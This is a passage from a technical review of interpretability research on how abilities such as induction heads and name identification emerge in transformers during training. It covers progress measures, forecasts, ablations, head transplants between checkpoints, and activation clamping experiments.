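and λ is the coefficient. With one weight *x* and a loss of $x^2$, the region stretches from $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of $x^4$, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. A low value means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unaffected. Real networks have too many weights for anyone to calculate the volume, so researchers estimate λ by random sampling around the checkpoint.

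*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks this coefficient alongside structure and behaviour in transformers in two settings, and presents the results as preliminary evidence of a link between them. Barez and colleagues report that changes in its estimated value coincide with recognisable events, including the formation of specialised attention heads. A change in the coefficient can therefore indicate that the network has reorganised, but identifying which component changed requires a separate analysis.

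Another group of measures concerns how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant to the extent that they carry the same information, and synergistic to the extent that together they carry information none of them has alone. If two neurons each encode a separate random bit, the parity of the two bits is purely synergistic, because neither neuron alone helps predict it. A rise in synergy is therefore a sign that neurons have begun to work jointly, regardless of what they compute.

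Researchers can use hidden Markov models to identify phases in ordinary training metrics. The method assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical metric values, and infers the sequence of states that best fits the data. Hu and colleagues (2023), as described by Barez and colleagues, use switches between states to flag candidate events. This can detect a simultaneous shift in several metrics even when no single metric changes dramatically. But a model with discrete states will divide even a smooth trend into phases, so a switch needs independent confirmation before anyone calls it a phase change.

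POLCA, the method that Kangaslahti and colleagues used to find hidden breakthroughs, works on the losses of individual examples. Suppose the weights move by Δθ over a short stretch of training, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example *i*. To a first approximation, the change in that loss is

$$\Delta L_i\approx\sum_j (g_i\cdot u_j)(\Delta\theta\cdot u_j)$$

where the $u_j$ are perpendicular directions that cover the movement. A large fall along one direction can cancel a rise along another, leaving the total flat. POLCA keeps these terms separate and groups examples whose terms follow similar paths. The groups suggest which examples depend on the same newly learned skill, though a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

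### Why the evidence is useful and where it falls short

The practical case for progress measures is strong. They usually take less compute than retraining, and they work on models that a researcher could never afford to train. They can also reveal changes inside a model while its behaviour stays the same.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports measurements of the public Pythia models in which an internal score rose before behaviour gave any warning of a sudden change. After 1.07 billion training tokens, an early-layer head already had a previous-token score of 0.37, about ten times its baseline. The highest induction score was only 0.019, and the models were barely better at predicting repeated random sequences than new ones. At the next saved checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and repetition lowered the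 loss by 9.7 nats.

A change that precedes generalisation doesn't necessarily cause it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The curvature of the loss in certain directions grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. When Xu increased the curvature artificially, the network didn't generalise any sooner. A researcher with only the checkpoints could easily have mistaken the curvature for the cause.

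Choosing a measure after seeing the results creates a different problem, because with enough candidates some will fit by chance. In a separate study of 466 grokking runs, Howe found a spectral measure that seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance. On new runs, it gave false alarms when the network never generalised. The measure had mostly been detecting which runs had received an experimental intervention, which further analysis of the original data might not have revealed.

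Even measures that pass such a test may not favour one explanation. Researchers have proposed signatures of grokking in Fourier components, weights, curvature and information shared between neurons, and all of these can change around the same event. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that existing accounts of grokking don't agree. Some researchers take information-theoretic measures as evidence of a phase transition in the physicist's sense, while others argue that grokking is more like the slow relaxation of a glass.

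### Forecasts made before the event

If a measure gives early warning, researchers should be able to use it before they know the outcome. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, meaning that researchers study the completed mechanism, choose a measure, and then find that it moved early in the saved checkpoints. In a prospective test, researchers fix the measure, the threshold and the predicted time in advance. They also need runs in which the ability never appears, so that they can count false alarms.

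*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) addresses some of this by reporting thresholds, false-positive rates and lead times for a signal that rises around grokking. It explicitly separates locating the change from explaining it.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a formula for when grokking will occur. Spectral entropy measures how evenly variation is spread over different directions, and the level at which grokking occurred differed by less than 3% between seeds. But in one comparison, five seeds followed nearly the same path, and the number of steps they took differed by a factor of 2.9. Forecasting when a run will grok therefore requires an estimate of how fast it is progressing as well as how far it has come.

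Howe's main experiment is the most direct prospective test of the induction-head precursor. It began with 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and learned, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, to copy repeated sequences in an artificial language. An alarm went off when a model's previous-token score reached 0.10, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared. The order of the alarms almost matched the order in which the models learned (a rank correlation of 0.977).

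A threshold on the ordinary training loss produced the same rank correlation, so the correlation alone gives no reason to prefer the internal measure. But the internal measure gave earlier warning. In a typical run, the loss crossed its threshold only 50 steps before the event, when the change was practically under way.

Howe then fixed the rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The rule held for all ten wider models trained on less repetitive data, and for nine of ten models trained on a different language. Howe also trained 21 models in which induction couldn't form, for example because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm, including fifteen in the first experiment and three in each of the two tests.

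The alarm failed in a language that Howe designed to defeat it. In that language, the previous token helps the model predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so previous-token heads are useful on their own. The alarm went off in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked induction, so previous-token heads are not sufficient for the ability to develop. Requiring an early improvement in copying alongside the internal signal removed all ten false alarms. Finding this out required altered training runs, because ordinary checkpoints contain no cases in which the precursor forms but the ability can't.

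The delay also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule was right for all five models at a new learning rate, but five successes are not many, since a rule that is right 70% of the time would get all five right about once in six attempts. The predicted range is also wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is 1,375 steps, while the original 30 runs spanned only 1,750 steps altogether.

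These are still real forecasts, and they go beyond the retrospective evidence Barez and colleagues describe. They cover one ability with a known precursor in very small models, and Howe recorded the predictions in his own public repository rather than with a third party.

### How much depends on chance

Forecasting is harder because runs of the same model can learn a task at different times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models learned it at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller ones never did, and those that did learned it at widely different steps. Larger models learned earlier on average.

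They count an ability as present when the correct token becomes the model's most likely answer to a single prompt. This all-or-nothing criterion can exaggerate differences between runs, but they also plotted the probability of the correct token, and it rose abruptly too. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found more regularity, with abilities generally emerging at similar stages across seeds apart from some outliers. Results on single prompts may simply vary more than results on broad tests.

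Because of this randomness, someone who knows only the architecture and the data can estimate a typical time or a probability of success before training starts, but can't predict the outcome of a particular run. The randomness matters less once training is under way. In Howe's experiment, the runs also had different seeds, and the precursor still put them in nearly the right order. Barak and colleagues' results on parity networks suggest that the initial weights may determine much of the variation, although nobody can yet predict the timing from a language model's initial weights.

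Runs that never learn are harder to interpret. A small Pythia model that still fails at its last checkpoint, step 143,000, might have succeeded with more training or might never have succeeded. An alarm in such a run could therefore be false or just early, and we can't tell which from the saved checkpoints.

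## Ablations and transplants on saved checkpoints

A progress measure can show that a head has formed without showing that the model uses it. To find out what a model uses, researchers run checkpoint tests, in which they alter part of a saved model, run it without further training, and compare its performance with the original's. Restricted and excluded loss come from such tests on waves in the logits, but most checkpoint tests alter whole attention heads.

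### What each test changes

| Test | What researchers do | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-out ablation | Remove a component or a group of them | Does the model need it for its current performance? |
| Keep-only-one ablation | Remove every component of a type except one | Can this one do the job without the others? |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Remove a head's output but hold all attention patterns fixed | What does the head contribute, apart from steering later heads' attention? |
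| Activation graft | Insert the output that a head produces in a later checkpoint | Would the later output help the earlier model? |
| Parameter transplant | Copy in a head's weights from a later checkpoint | Would what the head has learned help the earlier model? |

Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablations on their small models without MLP layers. They ran the model once to save its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and one head's output removed. In an induction circuit, an ordinary knock-out of the previous-token head stops the induction head from finding its match, so the loss rises. With the patterns fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token, and the previous-token head appears to matter much less. Both results are correct, but a researcher who ran only the pattern-preserving version could overlook the previous-token head's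 role in the circuit.

They also compared the effect of removing each head with the model's change across the phase change. For each token in a fixed sample, take the loss before the phase change minus the loss after it. The list of these differences is the before-and-after vector. Removing head *h* from the later model gives a second list:

$$v_i=L_i^{before}-L_i^{after},\qquad d_i^{(h)}=L_i^{after,\ without\ h}-L_i^{after}$$

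If removing the head undoes the phase change, the two vectors point in the same direction. This comparison is more informative than average loss because a phase change makes some tokens harder to predict, such as "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage. Removing a head responsible for the change should lower the loss on those tokens and raise it on the ones that became easier. Removing a head that helps predict all tokens should raise the loss on both groups.

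### When heads cover for each other

Redundancy can make either kind of ablation misleading. In Singh and colleagues' character model, knocking out Head 3 lowers accuracy by about 1%, which makes the head look unimportant, but Head 3 alone reaches about 98% accuracy, which makes it look like the whole mechanism.

Scoring by accuracy makes this redundancy harder to see. Suppose the right answer's logit beats the next best by 10, and two heads contribute 5 each. Removing either head leaves a margin of 5, so no answers change, while removing both reduces the margin to zero. Measuring the margin would show that each head contributes half.

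But a continuous metric doesn't always reveal redundancy. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B completes strings of nested brackets of four types. Their metric, the contrast, is the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of one fixed wrong bracket. They set the outputs of the eight first-layer heads to zero, one at a time and all together, and recorded how far the contrast fell.

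| Training step | Fall with all eight removed | Sum of the eight separate falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000 the unaltered model's contrast was 3.55, so removing the group destroyed most of it. The separate effects added up to only 0.078. Some were negative, but their absolute values added up to only 0.462, so cancellation doesn't explain the gap. By the end of training the joint and separate effects were much closer, although the unaltered contrast was almost the same, at 3.54.

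Redundancy can therefore distort estimates of when a mechanism matters as well as how much. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that these heads became important late in training, even though their joint effect was falling by then. Testing groups avoids this mistake, but eight heads form 255 possible groups, and Pythia-1B has 144 heads and MLP layers in total. In practice, researchers need a hypothesis about which components work together before they can test them as a group.

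### A dip below chance

Checkpoint tests can also identify components that make a model worse. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on a task called indirect object identification. The model must continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once.

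Early in training, all three models prefer the repeated name for a time. At step 2,000, the smallest model favours the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, when random guessing would give 50%. It then recovers to near-perfect accuracy. Its loss on ordinary text falls steadily throughout, so the dip isn't visible in the average loss. The dip also occurs in nine other training runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights.

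At the dip, the model on average favors the repeated name over the right one. Its average logit difference (the right name's logit minus the repeated name's) is −0.75, compared with 3.79 at the end of training. But it doesn't confidently predict the repeated name, since its most likely next token is neither name on nearly 99% of the prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin's explanation is that some heads first learn to copy the repeated name into the output, and another head later learns to suppress it.

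To test the copying part, they looked for heads whose replacement improved the early model's answers, and found 21 of 144 in the smallest model. They then tested this fixed set on new names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats, because an output taken from another prompt could have introduced a rival name and improved the score for the wrong reason. The logit difference rose by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models, in order of size.

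That result shows that the heads do harm, but not that they do it by copying. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that these heads read from the first "John", substituting a different name. In every model, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, as expected if they copy whatever name they find.

To study suppression, they chose a head in the finished model and then examined it at earlier checkpoints. They replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, that head directs 93% of its attention from the final position to the second "John", and its output lowers John's logit. That share of attention is under 1% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, when the model is starting to recover.

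### Grafts and transplants

The suppressing head grows as performance recovers, but this timing alone doesn't show that the head causes the recovery. To test whether its growth could explain the improvement, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully developed head into the checkpoint where performance was lowest.

They did this in two ways. Write $f(x;W)$ for the output of a head with weights *W* that reads the input *x*:

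$$\text{original: } f(x_{early};W_{early})\qquad \text{graft: } f(x_{late};W_{late})\qquad \text{transplant: } f(x_{early};W_{late})$$

In the graft, the researchers run the finished model on the prompt and insert its head's activation into the early model. In the transplant, they copy the head's query, key, value and output weights into the early model, which computes a new output from its own activations.

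The transplant is the stronger test of what the head has learned, because the input still comes from the early model and any improvement must come from the head's new weights. A grafted activation also depends on what the finished model's earlier layers have learned, so it could help even if the head had changed little and only received better input. A failed transplant would be harder to interpret than a successful one, since the early model might not yet provide the input that the finished head depends on. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two operations as answers to different questions and don't rank them.

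The transplants succeeded in all three models:

| Model size | Early logit difference | After transplant | End of training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% |

Transplanting one head's weights was therefore enough to reverse the average preference, but not to match the finished model's performance. In the 410-million-parameter model, also transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share from 68% to 88%.

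Weights from a finished model don't help merely because that model is better. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed −5%, 11% and 6% of the gap. Similarly, in the smallest model, grafting the suppressing head raised the logit difference by 0.58, while grafting another head with an output of similar size raised it by only 0.01.

What the head computes must have changed during training. If the early head had already done the right thing but too weakly, amplifying its output should have helped, but multiplying it by sixteen moved the smallest model's logit difference only from −0.75 to −0.54.

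### Mechanisms that move or change

Tests like these compare the same head at different times, but a different head can take over the same function during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. They estimated the importance of every connection, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all other activations with those from a contrasting prompt. This resembles a keep-only-one ablation but keeps a whole circuit.

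In the name task, they found that the overall algorithm persisted even when the heads carrying out its steps changed. A fall in one head's ablation effect therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the mechanism. Tracing a head backwards from the end of training, as Dahiya and Blondin did, has a related weakness, because it can miss a different head that did the same job earlier. In both GPT-2 training runs they studied, for example, the suppressing head was almost inactive early on and important at the end, though it was a different head in each run.

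A circuit can also become less necessary while the task stays the same. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in OLMo-2-1B, a public model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Their necessity score compares the accuracy left after removing a circuit with the accuracy left after removing an equally large random set of similar components:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random set}-\text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

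In the name task, the necessity of the largest circuit considered was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage. After a short final stage on curated data, it fell to 9 to 13%. The computation might have spread over more components, or removing a random set might have become almost as damaging as removing the circuit. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it is a difference between two accuracies. It is even harder to interpret on most of the other tasks, where the model was near chance for most of training and had little accuracy to lose.

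Sometimes an attention head's function changes during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Inserting that output into another prompt makes the model more likely to do the same task. They ablated heads in 12 language models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

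This doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much the loss falls over a long text, not how well a model learns a task from examples. But it limits what ablations of a finished model can show about its history. Induction could have been essential to the development of these heads and still have little effect on the task by the end of training.

### What a large ablation effect can mean

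Setting a head's output to zero removes its contribution, but it also gives later layers an input that may never have occurred during training, which may cause some of the damage. Ji and colleagues compared zeroing a head's output with replacing it with its average at each position. In one set of bracket strings, zeroing the eight first-layer heads lowered the contrast by 1.78, while using the averages lowered it by only 0.14. Most of what zeroing removed therefore hardly varied from string to string. The later layers relied on it, but it carried little information about which brackets were open.

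Averages and activations from other prompts are usually better replacements than zeros, but the choice between them also matters. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of early MLP layers in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at the lowest point of the dip. Accuracy rose from 30% to 60% with outputs from matched prompts, and to 47% with averages. An effect is more convincing if it appears with several replacements. Li and Subramani, for instance, repeated their main experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions as with zeros.

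An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Removing one head requires zeroing its slice before the multiplication, because afterwards every slice contains part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) identifies existing code that zeroes the slice afterwards. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

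Even a correct ablation needs a comparison. Some head will always have the largest effect, and measuring that effect on the same prompts used to choose the head will tend to overstate it. Huang chose the top five heads on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads did as much damage as the chosen five, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers.

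These heads clearly matter, but their role is uncertain. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, which induction heads can do, but three of the five heads are in the first layer, where no head can be an induction head. Huang tested whether removing the five heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, and the result was inconclusive (*p* = 0.078). A larger run, planned in advance, gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.274).

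The comparison with arithmetic had to use log-probabilities because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, and accuracy can't fall below zero. Copying accuracy was 99.5%, and when accuracy is that high, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. This may be partly why the 1% loss from removing Head 3 in the character model looks small.

In larger tests, ablations often lack specificity. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one of their two extraction methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but the neurons varied greatly from one prompt to the next.

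Random components are also a weak comparison if the chosen heads differ from them in obvious ways. Dahiya and Blondin therefore compared their copying heads with 200 sets of heads that were similar in properties such as attention to the names. In the public 160-million-parameter model, replacing the copying heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, and no matched set raised it by more than 0.06. In a second model of the same size, which they trained separately, the copying heads raised it by 0.319 and the highest matched set by 0.316. The evidence that these particular heads matter is strong in the first model and much weaker in the second.

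Huang arranges claims about a component on a ladder: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Decodability means that someone can read a piece of information from the model's activations. Huang places the five heads on the third rung, intervention effect, because removing them has an effect that holds up on new prompts but isn't clearly specific to copying.

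The copying study illustrates why decodability ranks so low. At the lowest point of the dip, Dahiya and Blondin could read from the activations whether a name had appeared before. Accuracy fell from 32% to 29% when they subtracted this signal once at each prompt's second name, and to 23% when they subtracted four times as much. If the signal had caused the wrong preference, removing it should have raised accuracy.

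### Using a component and forming it

If a head passes all these checks and has a clear, specific effect at every checkpoint, then the model uses the head throughout training. The head's formation still might not have caused the phase change.

The product model provides a simple counterexample. Hold *c* at 1 from the start, let *a* and *b* grow from 0.01, and ablate *c* at each checkpoint by setting it to zero. The loss rises by

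$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$$

| Time | Product *ab* | Rise in loss when *c* is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.495 |

The effect of ablating *c* is tiny on the plateau and grows abruptly as the loss drops, even though *c* itself never changes. The effect grows because *a* and *b* grow, which makes *c* useful. A researcher might easily but wrongly conclude from the ablations that *c* formed during the drop and caused it.

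This objection also applies to an inference by Tigges and colleagues. They found that heads known to be important for the name task emerged at about the same time as the ability or just before it, and concluded that they could be "reasonably sure" the heads were responsible for its emergence. Their evidence is better than the ablation curve in this example because they measured the heads' own behaviour as it developed. But another change at the same time could still have made the heads useful, or caused both the heads and the ability to appear.

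A transplant deals with part of this problem because it changes only one head in the early model. It shows that the finished head would have helped at that point, but not that the ability depended on it, since training might have produced another head to do the same job. It also doesn't explain why the head formed when it did. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that they can't explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression might be useful only once the model has started to copy the repeated name, or the training data might determine the order. To find out, they say, researchers would have to change the data or interfere with copying during training, then see what happens to suppression.

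## Clamping activations during training: the induction-head experiment

Singh and colleagues used clamping to interfere with the induction circuit while it formed. They held chosen activations at set values throughout training while gradients trained the rest of the network. They had first tried this on the three-vector model, and they borrowed the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch particular neurons on or off.

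A clamp can turn off a component for a whole training run, or it can supply the output the component would produce once trained. The second use is more unusual because it shows how the other components develop when that output is available from the start. Earlier attempts to manipulate learning mostly added a term to the loss, which encourages or discourages a structure without setting it directly.

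### A phase change with one induction head

The model is the small transformer from the character task, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Fifty characters form 1,225 pairs. Five labels form ten pairs, and Singh and colleagues hold back two of these for testing, leaving eight for training. Each combination of character pair and label pair has eight arrangements, depending on which character comes first, which label it gets and which character the model has to label at the end. That makes 1,225 × 8 × 8 = 78,400 training sequences.

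The runs with a single active second-layer head showed that the extra heads speed up learning but aren't needed for it. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and is also the first to emerge in the full model. The other heads don't keep the same order. Head 1 is the second to emerge in the full model but was the third slowest on its own, perhaps because Head 3 helps it when both are active. When Singh and colleagues trained Head 3 with just one other head, the loss curve came close to the full model's, so most of the speed-up seems to need only two heads.

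In these runs, the phase change occurs even when only one second-layer head is active. The heads' contributions do add up in the finished model, but adding up several induction heads can't be what makes the change sharp. This rules out the explanation that Barez and colleagues attribute to the paper, that many heads develop gradually and their combined effect produces the sharp change. The cause must lie within a single induction circuit, so the clamping experiments use only Head 3 in the second layer.

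### Five steps inside the circuit

Singh and colleagues divide the work of the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the position before it.
2. The head copies what it finds there into the current position, so that each label's position also holds the preceding character.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
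4. It matches the query to the key that holds the same character.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

The third step is called routing. After the first layer, the vector at a label's position is the sum of the label and the preceding character. The second-layer head uses the character for its key and the label for its value, so it must learn which directions in the vector carry each. Query and key routing is grouped with matching, and value routing is grouped with copying the label.

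Most earlier research concentrated on matching and often treated copying as the easy part. Researchers can use the clamps to test whether copying really is easy and whether it affects when the phase change happens.

### What each clamp supplies

In the example sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the letters stand for characters, the digits for labels, and the correct answer is 0.

Singh and colleagues clamped the first step by fixing the attention pattern of one first-layer head so that every position attended only to the position before it. The head still had to learn what to copy.

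To clamp the whole first-layer computation, they ran the second layer twice on each sequence. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the first pass used the input "A A 0 B A", in which the second, third and fourth positions hold the token that came before them and the first and last keep their own. They saved the second layer's attention patterns from this pass. The second pass used the original sequence with the saved patterns, so the layer could match on the preceding characters and copy from the actual labels.

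Clamping the match was simpler. The clamp fixed Head 3's attention at 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else, so the head could copy only that label.

To clamp the copying of the label, the researchers used the scores that Head 3 gave to the two labels, before their conversion into attention weights, as the model's output logits. They set the logits of all other labels to minus one billion, which makes their probability practically zero. The model then answers correctly whenever the head gives the correct label's position the higher score, without having to learn how to turn attention into an answer.

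| What they fixed | Steps left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token attention | 2 to 5 | Similar to the unclamped run |
| Whole first-layer computation | 3 to 5 | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 sequences |
| Matching, including the first layer | 3 for values, and 5 | Smooth exponential fall |
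| Label copying | 1, 2, 3 for queries and keys, and 4 | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 sequences |
| First layer and label copying | 3 for queries and keys, and 4 | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |

The paper's main text gives these lengths in "iterations", but its appendix measures runs in sequences seen. At 32 sequences per batch, the lengths correspond to roughly 6,250, 2,340 and 1,560 weight updates. Singh and colleagues don't define where a phase change begins and ends, so the lengths are best read as approximate.

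The second row of the table is surprising, because previous-token attention is a common progress measure for induction heads. In Howe's experiments, it was a useful early sign of when copying would appear. But when Singh and colleagues supplied perfect previous-token attention in the character model from the first update, the phase change came only slightly earlier or later, depending on which heads they clamped. The two results are compatible, since they come from different models and a measure can predict when a change will happen without controlling its timing. Clamping all eight first-layer heads this way, however, slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads normally help the second layer copy labels, which they can't do if they all have to attend to the previous token.

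### How the curves lead to three subcircuits

The reasoning comes from the three-vector model. If a part learns along a smooth exponential curve when everything else is in place, it probably contains no smaller parts that depend on each other to learn. If a phase change remains, the steps still to learn probably include at least two parts that depend on each other in this way.

With matching fixed, the loss fell smoothly, so label copying looks like a single part. With label copying fixed, a phase change remained, so the rest of the circuit contains at least two. Fixing the first layer as well made the curve much smoother, which suggests that the division lies between the first layer and the second layer's matching. Singh and colleagues therefore propose three interacting subcircuits:

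- The previous-token layer consists of steps 1 and 2.
- Query-key matching consists of step 4 and the part of step 3 that routes queries and keys.
- Label copying consists of step 5 and the part of step 3 that routes values.

A simplified formula, which is not from the paper, shows why the clamps separate these parts. Let *r* measure how much previous-token information reaches the label's position, *q* how strongly the second-layer head uses it to match, and *k* how strongly the head copies a label to the output. Early in training, attention is nearly even across positions. The correct label's lead over the other label in the output is then roughly

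$$m\propto r\,q\,k,\qquad L=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

where *L* is the loss for a choice between the two labels. When *m* is zero, *L* is log 2, the height of the plateau. As in the product models, improving one factor helps little while the other two are small.

Fixing the match leaves *m* proportional to *k* alone, and *L* falls from the start. Fixing the first layer leaves *m* proportional to *qk*, and fixing label copying leaves it proportional to *rq*. Each is a product of two factors, and both runs had a phase change. Fixing the first layer and label copying together leaves *m* proportional to *q* alone. The formula reproduces the qualitative pattern in the table.

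A simple product doesn't explain how long the drop lasted, though. In the earlier calculation with three numbers, fixing some of them shortened the wait before the drop but hardly changed the drop's duration. In the transformer, the drop itself shortened from about 200,000 sequences to 75,000 or fewer, so something else must also be affecting its speed.

None of the five clamps fixes matching and label copying while leaving the first layer to learn, which would correspond to leaving only *r*. So the experiments don't directly show that the previous-token layer learns smoothly by itself. Its two steps, attending and copying, could interact in the same way as the larger parts do. Adding this sixth clamp would be a natural way to check.

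### Why they fixed activations and not weights

A more obvious way to supply a finished part is to copy in its trained weights and freeze them, which Singh and colleagues tried first. They trained three networks from different random seeds (5, 6 and 7), and all three learned induction circuits. They then froze the first layer of each trained network and trained a new second layer on top of it, each time starting the second layer from seed 5's initial weights.

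The second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed than with the other two, even though all three first layers had already learned to attend to the previous token and copy it. Each first layer probably wrote this information in a different direction in the residual stream. A second layer with the matching initial weights would read it more easily.

The result of freezing weights therefore depends on both whether the part is present and how well its format suits the rest of the network. A researcher who used only the first layers from seeds 6 and 7 could have underestimated how much a finished first layer helps. This problem also affects transplants between independently trained models, but not Dahiya and Blondin's, which moved heads between checkpoints of the same run.

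Activation clamps avoid the problem by specifying what a perfect component would do, regardless of which weights might produce that behavior. However, researchers have to know what the perfect behavior is. They do in the character task, because exactly one of the two labels is correct. They also can't use a clamp for a computation that has no clear description in terms of activations.

### The same parts measured from checkpoints

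Singh and colleagues compared two of their clamps with progress measures. To compute these measures, they corrected the attention pattern in each checkpoint of an ordinary training run, without training the checkpoint further. They corrected the previous-token attention for one measure and the induction head's attention for the other. The loss after each correction shows how well the remaining steps work at that checkpoint.

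Both methods show that the network learns label copying alone sooner than the larger group of steps that remains after correcting previous-token attention. The method that needs less compute would have been enough to find out which develops first.

Both groups appear to emerge in a phase change under the progress measures, but under the clamps only the larger group does, while label copying improves smoothly from the start. The three-vector model showed the same difference. In the ordinary run, copying the label the head attends to helps little until the head attends to the right one, so until then there is little pressure to copy well.

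Singh and colleagues also varied the strength of the clamp. They fixed how one second-layer head divided its attention between the two labels and left the other heads free to learn. They defined the clamp's strength as the attention on the correct label minus the attention on the wrong one, so a strength of 0.4 means attention of 0.7 and 0.3. At full strength, the loss fell exponentially. As they weakened the clamp, the loss fell more slowly, and at zero the usual phase change returned because the model had to rely on its other heads. This graded effect is better evidence than a single comparison because it shows the phase change returning as the clamp weakens.

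The results at negative strengths show that a clamped network can learn quickly by a route that the unclamped network wouldn't take. At −1, the head attends only to the wrong label, but the loss again falls exponentially. The network learns to copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw such heads in ordinary runs with two possible labels, but not with more. They suggest that networks don't learn this mechanism with more labels because an imperfect version of it works poorly across different pairs of labels.

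### Explaining delays caused by the data

If the three subcircuits affect the timing of the phase change, they should help explain why some datasets delay it. Increasing the number of characters or labels delays it in the ordinary model, but the loss curve doesn't show whether the two delays have the same cause. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the clamped runs with different numbers of characters and labels.

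| Change to the data | Matching, learned alone | Label copying, learned alone | Both, with the first layer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | Slower | About the same | Slower |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower | Slower |

Their explanation is that with more characters, the head has to distinguish more possible matches, and with more labels, it has to copy more possible answers accurately. The decomposition is useful because, as the last column shows, both changes to the data would have looked alike if the researchers had fixed only the first layer and watched the whole induction head form.

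The two results in the table that show no slowing are weaker evidence than they appear. The clamp that isolates matching makes the head compare one character with another and sends its scores straight to the output. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the labels no longer affect the loss, so adding more of them could hardly make a difference. In the ordinary model, labels and copied characters share the same vectors, so more labels could also make the characters harder to read, an effect this clamp would hide. Similarly, the clamp that isolates copying already attends to the right label, so the head never has to distinguish characters.

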